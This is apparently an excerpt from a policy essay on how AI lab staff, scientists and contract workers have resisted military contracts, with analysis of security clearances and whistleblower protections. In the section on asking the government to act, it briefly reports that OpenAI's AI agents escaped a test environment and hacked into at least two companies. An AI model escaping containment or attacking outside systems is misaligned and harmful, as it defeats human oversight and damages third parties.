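On 9 March, 37 people from Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit (count from Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American lab would harm the country's competitiveness. Their support may have seemed more credible because they worked for Anthropic's competitors. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on grounds the company itself had raised, so the brief probably made little difference. In October, 17 former officials filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit case (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

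### OpenAI's changed wording

OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days. It began the changes before its two best-known departures, so the departures did not cause them, though Altman may have feared such departures. He announced on 2 March that he was working with the Pentagon on additions to the text. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, said the next day that he was leaving for Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, announced her resignation on 7 March.

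The two also gave different reasons for leaving. Kalinowski said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she also expressed deep respect for Altman and his team. Schwarzer praised Anthropic's talent and values and said he wanted to return to hands-on research. The part of his post that Low quotes doesn't mention the Pentagon, so his departure is a weaker example of a protest resignation.

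Customers also put pressure on OpenAI. Some boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude overtook it as the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that the rush to sign had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was due to staff and how much to customers.

This resembles Putnam's case of a negotiator who signs before finding that his own side objects. The Pentagon agreed to the changes quickly, probably because it had few alternatives after banning Anthropic, and Google had not yet signed. The amendment tightened the wording on surveillance. In July OpenAI published principles in which it says its contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The weapons clause itself is narrower than the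 company's summary.

### Google's classified contract

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a classified agreement with the Pentagon. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued mainly that Google cannot monitor its models on networks not connected to the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to respect any limits (The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). Google signed the agreement within days and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures.

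Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. In Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he didn't expect Google to care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He reasoned that a few people who are very hard to replace drive most AI work, so he might need to persuade only ten of them, or perhaps only Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passed it to policy staff, and Turner says nothing came of it.

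Turner resigned in June. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he wrote in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* that the agreement contained no concessions to employees with ethical concerns. He asked when employees would win a binding provision if they couldn't win one on this contract. Hirschman's account of officials who stayed on during the Vietnam War raises the same doubt about influence from within. Turner's essay is one participant's version, and he acknowledges that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations.

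His theory about scarce staff remains untested. Turner doesn't believe Dean used his influence to stop the deal. Dean left Google that summer to start a company with three colleagues, after Pichai tried in several meetings to keep them. Turner found no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason. Pichai's efforts suggest that losing Dean was a significant loss for Google, but they don't show whether a threat to leave in April would have changed the contract.

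Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch said Google's governance was not good enough for military and classified uses (Mint, *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). Liguori had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She later said that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently and has safe channels for employees' concerns (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*).

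All three resigned after Google had signed, when leaving could no longer deter it from making the agreement. Future departures could still deter the company from renewing the agreement or signing a larger one. But if the strongest objectors have already left by then, Hirschman's argument suggests that the company will face less pressure.

Some of the remaining staff are trying to gain more influence through a union. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to approve a ballot at DeepMind. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired. If the unions win recognition, British law will require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers it serves. A union could still protect staff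 who speak up and help them organise faster in a future dispute.

### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

| Campaign | Known support or cost to staff | Effect on the contract | Effect on the government's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | Google did not renew it | Other companies took over |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | An open letter | None | Continued |
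| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins and about 50 dismissals | None | Continued |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Protests and four dismissals in August | Microsoft cut off some services | The unit reportedly planned to use Amazon |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Public criticism from staff and customers | New wording on surveillance | Continued under the new wording |
| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures and at least three resignations | None that Turner could find | Went ahead |

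Part of the difference at Google is that fewer people took part. About 4,000 people signed in 2018, nearly 5% of a workforce of roughly 85,000. In 2026 about 1,000 signed, or 0.5% of roughly 190,000. Many may not have heard about the contract, because Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating one, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan. A former engineer who resigned over Maven said that Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that project, and that layoffs had weakened tech workers generally.

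The government's alternatives had also improved. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, the Pentagon would have lost one of eight suppliers. Refusal had also become riskier for Google, which had just seen the Pentagon try to cut off Anthropic's other customers. The Pentagon had not tried this with Google when it withdrew in 2018.

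Public campaigns are a biased sample, which could understate or overstate employees' influence on company decisions. If managers quietly avoid contracts that they expect staff to oppose, nobody writes a letter and the table omits a success. Google was wary of defence work for years after Maven, which suggests that this happened. But a company may also credit its staff with a decision it wanted to make for commercial reasons. The table is better evidence about what happened to the government's work. In these six cases, public reports don't show that employees stopped a government from getting a capability it wanted.

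### Asking the government to act

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs called for more US government involvement in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which requested American support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, so the statement was not a protest by staff against management.

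A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Altman later said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why this is difficult. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. Researchers who quit a fast-moving lab often go to work for a competitor, so their leaving doesn't solve the problem either.

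The February letter had failed for the same reason, because a rival lab was willing to do the government's work. A government can overcome this problem by applying one limit to every lab in its territory, and an international agreement could extend that limit to labs in other countries. "Pacing the Frontier" also makes such limits easier to impose, since a lab is less likely to lose staff over a rule they asked for. But the signatories asked for the tools to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown, which made the statement easier to sign. The statement did not commit the government to anything, and the White House accord that followed in September was voluntary.

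Liguori doubts that concerns about future AI and objections to current contracts support each other. In her view, talk of "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. The two campaigns would also affect the labs differently. A common limit on development would leave each lab's competitive position roughly unchanged, while a single company that refused to serve the Pentagon would lose a customer.

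### Staff and elected governments

Many officials and executives think that a lab's employees should not limit what an elected government may do, since nobody elected those employees. Altman said in March that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan took this to be a remark about Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in its July principles that companies should help to inform decisions about national security, "not make them alone".

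Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, argues that it would be irresponsible to hold back while America's adversaries advance. He told Military.com that Google's staff can act on their principles because AI work pays them so well, according to *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026). Chell has a commercial interest, since his company uses AI in defence products, but he is right that a few thousand highly paid specialists do not represent the public.

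One reply to critics of employee dissent is that declining to do a job is different from preventing a government from doing it. At a conference in February 2026, the AI researcher Stuart Russell defended a company's right to refuse to sell its product for a certain purpose without facing "economic destruction" (quoted in Turner). A person who resigns makes a similar choice about their own work. The government can still hire someone else, as it did after Maven.

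This reply is weaker when the staff are harder to replace. A refusal by ten people whom nobody could replace would amount to a veto, as would a usage limit on the only available model. If one lab moved far ahead of the others, the government would need to train its own experts or pay the lab's staff enough to stay.

The appeal to democracy also does not apply equally to everyone. Liguori, an Italian living in London, objected to work for the American and Israeli militaries. She has no vote in either country, so it is hard to see why she should work on projects that their voters chose.

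Legislators could settle some of these disputes by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk uses. Such a law would take the decision away from lab employees and the Pentagon's contract lawyers. It would also prevent a lab from winning a contract by accepting a use that a rival's employees had refused to support.

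## Dissent in classified and contracted work

Employees who objected to Google's and OpenAI's Pentagon contracts could read about them in the news, sign open letters and explain publicly why they were leaving. Employees who object to a secret project may not be free to tell outsiders what the work is. But public money can also help objectors, because federal law protects some people who report wrongdoing on government contracts and grants.

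### The atomic scientists

The physicist Leo Szilard had helped persuade the American government to build an atomic bomb, but in July 1945 he circulated a petition against using it on Japan without warning. Seventy scientists on the Manhattan Project signed. They asked President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender first and let it accept or refuse them. Szilard sent the petition up the chain of command, but it never reached Truman. The government did not begin declassifying it until 1957.

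Many of Szilard's colleagues shared his doubts. In a poll of 150 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory that month, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Only 15% chose whatever use would be most effective militarily.

James Franck, another physicist in Chicago, joined the project on condition that he could give senior officials his opinion on using the bomb if the United States built one first. This guaranteed him a hearing but no influence over the decision. In June 1945 his committee recommended against a surprise attack on Japan and correctly predicted a nuclear arms race. Four leading scientists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

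Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. The authorities let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. In Hirschman's terms, he had exit without voice, so his departure could not prompt anyone else to reconsider.

In 1949 Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, led a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and he lost his position as a government adviser. Most of the charges concerned his past associations with Communists, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

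After a four-week hearing in April and May 1954, a panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract expired. It could have let the contract lapse, so it evidently wanted a public judgment against him. Oppenheimer kept his academic post in Princeton but never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

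### MIT and the missile-defence boycott

University scientists could protest more openly. On 4 March 1969, students and academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped work for a day to discuss the military uses of science. In November, police cleared away several hundred protesters who were blocking an entrance to the university's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and the Apollo spacecraft.

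A review panel had recommended that MIT keep the laboratory and move it towards civilian research, but the university could not find enough civilian money to replace the Pentagon's and decided in 1970 to give the laboratory up. It became an independent non-profit company, Draper, in 1973 and kept its military work. Draper still works on missile guidance, and in 2023 it had about 2,000 employees and revenue of $765 million. The protesters changed what MIT did, but the government still got the work done, as it did after Google left Project Maven.

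In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started a joint pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the plan President Reagan had announced in 1983 to shoot down nuclear missiles partly from space. According to the pledge's text, reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), the signatories believed that the government wanted prestigious universities involved in order to win support in Congress, so they aimed to deny the programme that prestige.

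By May 1986, 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and Physics Today reported majorities in 59 physics departments. The signatories included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist and one of the organisers, put the later total at close to 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. He thought SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection.

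Supporters and opponents alike doubted that the boycott would cripple the programme, as the headline of the Los Angeles Times article suggests. Universities did only a small part of the research. Congress gave Reagan less money for SDI than he requested, as the boycott's supporters had hoped, but it also had a large budget deficit and technical doubts to consider, so nobody can say how much the boycott contributed.

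Signing the petition against SDI money could leave some scientists short of funding. In *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a newspaper report from October 1985, a physicist who had organised the petition at his university admitted that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers, and another said that other funding was getting tight. But physicists who had never planned to apply for SDI money gave up nothing by signing, so the number of signatures probably overstates how much research the programme lost.

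The boycott also divided SDI's critics. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had run DARPA's predecessor in the early 1960s, had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressing colleagues to refuse funds. His objection is stronger against a university ban than against a pledge that each scientist could decline to sign. Still, a young researcher in a department where most professors had signed might not have felt free to apply for SDI funds.

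Some critics worked closer to SDI. Physics Today reported that scientists at industrial and national laboratories circulated their own petition. *Open Letter to Congress*, by Hohenberg, Kerrebrock and colleagues, presented scientists' and engineers' concerns to the legislators who controlled the budget. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, and published essays arguing that nobody could ever trust the system's software. His argument used no classified information, so he could publish it in full.

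Roy Woodruff ran weapons design at the Livermore laboratory, which was developing a secret X-ray laser for the Strategic Defense Initiative. When the physicist Edward Teller sent the White House an overoptimistic account of the laser in 1983, Woodruff drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director stopped him from sending it. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985, and the public did not learn about the dispute until 1987. Secrecy had made Teller's claims hard for outsiders to check, and the laboratory had an interest in leaving them uncorrected because they helped it win funding.

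### How clearances limit dissent

A government security clearance lets someone see secret information only if they also need it for a particular task. The most sensitive work is divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. An engineer may therefore know how one component works but not what the military uses it for, and cannot ask a colleague outside the compartment whether the project seems wrong.

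Classified work also reduces the number of people in a lab who could object. Foreign citizens normally cannot get an American clearance, which excludes many AI researchers. Others who dislike military work may decline to apply. As a result, the staff who know most about how the government uses a model will be those least likely to object to that use, while colleagues with stronger objections will have to learn about it from leaks and press reports.

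The obligation to keep secrets lasts for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the agency's permission. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made him give up his earnings from the book because he had broken his promise to submit it for review.

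The government can exclude a lab employee from classified work at every company, not just the one that employs them. William Greene, an executive at an aircraft company that did work for the US Navy, earned $18,000 a year until 1953, when he lost his clearance and, as a result, his job. No other aircraft company would hire him, and he became a draughtsman at an architectural firm for $4,400 a year. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959 because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a process in which he could not question the witnesses against him. Contractors' employees gained a right to a hearing the next year.

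In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that the decision to grant one belongs to the executive branch. A worker can sometimes challenge the procedure, but judges will rarely decide whether officials were right about the risk.

The government can also use clearances against an employer. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected little effect on its business, but Krebs resigned within days. A frontier lab with a large classified business would have more to lose by keeping an employee whom the president disliked.

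### What contractors' employees may report

Federal contracts also bring legal protection for whistleblowers. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* bars contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for certain disclosures. The U.S. Code's *10 USC 4701* (2023) gives almost identical protection to people on Defense Department and NASA projects. Section 4712 began as a four-year trial. In December 2016, Congress passed a bill that, according to a House committee report, would make the section permanent and extend both laws to people who work for an agency under a personal services contract.

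An employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- a gross waste of federal money
- an abuse of authority connected with a contract or grant
- a breach of a law, rule or regulation connected with a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The laws protect an employee who reports to a member of Congress or a congressional committee, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the official who oversees the contract, a law-enforcement agency or a court. They also protect a report to a manager or colleague responsible for investigating misconduct, but they do not protect someone who goes to a journalist or publishes an open letter.

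An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then decides whether to order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, damages and legal costs. If the agency refuses or takes more than 210 days, the employee can sue and ask for a jury. The employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

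Companies cannot remove these rights through an employment contract. They also cannot defend a reprisal by saying that an official asked for it, unless the request was a mandatory order that the official had authority to give. If a Pentagon official merely suggested that a lab remove an engineer who had complained to Congress, the lab would still be liable.

Neither law gives anyone a new right to reveal classified information, so an engineer with classified evidence must report it to someone cleared to see it. The laws also exclude the intelligence agencies and contractors' reports about those agencies' activities. *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, a fact sheet from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, directs readers to separate guidance for intelligence work. In 2018, Congress gave intelligence contractors their own protection, which also covers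 retaliation through their security clearances, but the executive branch, not a jury, enforces it.

Section 4701 also might not cover some of the Pentagon's agreements with the labs. It refers to contracts and grants, and a court might decide that an other transaction agreement, such as OpenAI's from 2025, is neither. The Pentagon could settle the question by writing the protection into each agreement.

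### California, Congress and ordinary labour law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whether or not the government pays their employer. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An ordinary engineer who discovers a danger would have to rely on other laws, and SB 53 does not cover contract workers.

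Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover far more people, including former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger from AI. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that staff would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

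| Law | Whom it protects | What they may do | Who may receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections 4712 and 4701 | Staff of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | Report waste, illegality or danger | Congress, watchdogs, contract officials, police, courts and certain managers |
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | Report catastrophic danger or breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
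| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Present and former staff and independent contractors | Report security weaknesses, illegality or danger | Congress, federal authorities and managers |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employees, but not supervisors or independent contractors | Act together over pay and working conditions | Anyone, including the press, within limits |

Other whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, which leaves a gap for AI dangers that no law yet forbids. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The contractor laws partly fill the gap because they cover specific dangers to public safety even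 when nobody has broken a rule.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced his AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups as supporters. He tried to pass it without a full debate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Whistleblower provisions also appear in a House draft described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* and in a package of AI bills mentioned in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

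None of these laws would have helped the engineers who resigned from Google because they objected to a lawful military contract. Labour law protects employees who protest together over pay or safety at work, but usually not over their company's choice of customers. Whistleblower laws help people who have evidence of misconduct or danger, and moral disagreement with a policy is not evidence of either.

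### Raters, annotators and outsourced engineers

Frontier labs also depend on contract workers supplied by an agency or other company. Some label images or write sample answers, and others rate a chatbot's replies so that developers can improve it. A lab can end its agreement with the supplier without dismissing anyone itself. It can also replace most of these workers more easily than its senior researchers. Independent contractors have no right under federal labour law to form a union.

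In August 2025, Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, Wired reported. Many were highly educated raters who checked answers from Gemini and Google's search summaries. They had been organising for better pay and job security. Raters hired through subcontractors earned about $18 to $22 an hour, compared with $28 to $32 for those GlobalLogic hired directly. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the company had dismissed them unfairly. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions.

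An earlier dispute came closer to whistleblowing. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's products through the supplier Appen, warned Congress that raters had too little time to check answers and that this could make Google's chatbot dangerous. Appen dismissed him and five colleagues within weeks, citing business conditions. Their union says Appen reinstated them with back pay after they complained to the labour board. The complaint was cheap and quick, and it gave the contract workers some power, but it did not win them more time for each task.

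Contract workers at another Google supplier, Cognizant, voted 41–0 to unionise in 2023. They worked on YouTube Music, not on training AI, but their case shows the difficulty contract workers face. The labour board decided that Google was their joint employer and had to negotiate with them, and Google appealed. The workers lost their jobs in February 2024 when Cognizant's contract ended, while some of them were asking Austin's city council for support.

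Workers outside the United States can be in an even weaker position. Time reported in 2023 that Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Sama ended the work eight months early, after a disagreement with OpenAI over what images it could collect. Sama could refuse the task, but its employees lost the work or moved to lower-paid projects.

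Public reports do not connect any of these disputes to a government contract. But contract workers have done military AI work, sometimes without knowing it. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had used the crowdwork company Figure Eight to label images for Project Maven. Some of the workers earned as little as $1 an hour. They did not know that they were helping a Pentagon drone programme, so unlike Google's own employees, they had no chance to protest against it.

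The best-documented complaint about government work concerns cloud computing, not AI models. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, whom Microsoft called digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that many escorts came through the staffing company Insight Global and that some lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

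A former Insight Global contractor warned a Pentagon hotline and several members of Congress about Microsoft's use of Chinese engineers for Pentagon work. The inspector general of the Pentagon's information technology agency interviewed him under oath in 2024, then closed the case and said the agency's managers should deal with it. Microsoft ended the practice only after ProPublica published its findings. The case supports the idea that low-ranking contract workers see risks that senior officials miss, but it also suggests that officials may not act on a report until it becomes public.

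Nobody can say how often contract workers object to government AI projects, or how often their objections succeed, because so few cases are documented. Labelling companies rarely identify their customers, and workers on short contracts may leave without complaining.

### What a funding government can learn

Protected disclosures can give a government information that a company would prefer to hide. In the earlier example of a research project paid in two stages, an employee who reported that the lab had faked the test result could save the government the whole second payment of 40. Woodruff had such information about the X-ray laser, and Congress might have received it sooner if he had had a protected way to report it there.

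The False Claims Act gives people a financial reason to report. It lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf for obtaining money dishonestly, and keep 15% to 30% of any money recovered. The contractor may have to pay three times the government's loss. In 2025 a research company affiliated with the Georgia Institute of Technology paid $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had neglected cybersecurity on work for DARPA and the Air Force and submitted a false security score. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case and received about $201,000.

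Private investors get much of their information through contracts, which can let a large investor demand accounts or attend board meetings. But no general law protects an employee who secretly tells an investor that a safety test was false. Federal law does protect employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Supreme Court extended that protection to employees of a listed company's contractors in 2014. Shareholders would normally learn what was reported only if the company or the authorities made it public.

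A government therefore gets a source of information that other funders lack. It doesn't have to spend much to get it, because section 4712 sets no minimum contract value, and a larger contract doesn't strengthen an employee's protection. The law's protection for reports of danger to the public is also not expressly limited to the funded work, so an engineer at a lab with one small federal contract could be protected when reporting a danger in the lab's commercial model, although a court might require a closer connection to the contract.

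Governments can also get this information without funding the labs. SB 53 protects reports to California, which pays the frontier labs little, and Grassley's bill would protect reports to federal authorities. If Congress passed it, the main extra information the government would get from funding a lab would be how well the lab was performing its contract.

The channel also depends on workers trusting the people who run it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Under section 4701, the defence secretary makes the first decision on whether to help a Pentagon contractor's employee, and may want a good relationship with the employer or be in a dispute with it. An employee who can eventually take the case to a jury has some protection against a biased decision, but may spend seven months without a salary first.

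Some disclosures would concern the government's own conduct. An engineer might discover that the Pentagon was breaking a lab's limits on surveillance and tell Congress, which could strengthen the lab's position in the next negotiation. The protection is weakest for disclosures about surveillance, because the NSA and other intelligence agencies would probably carry it out, and both contractor laws exclude those agencies.
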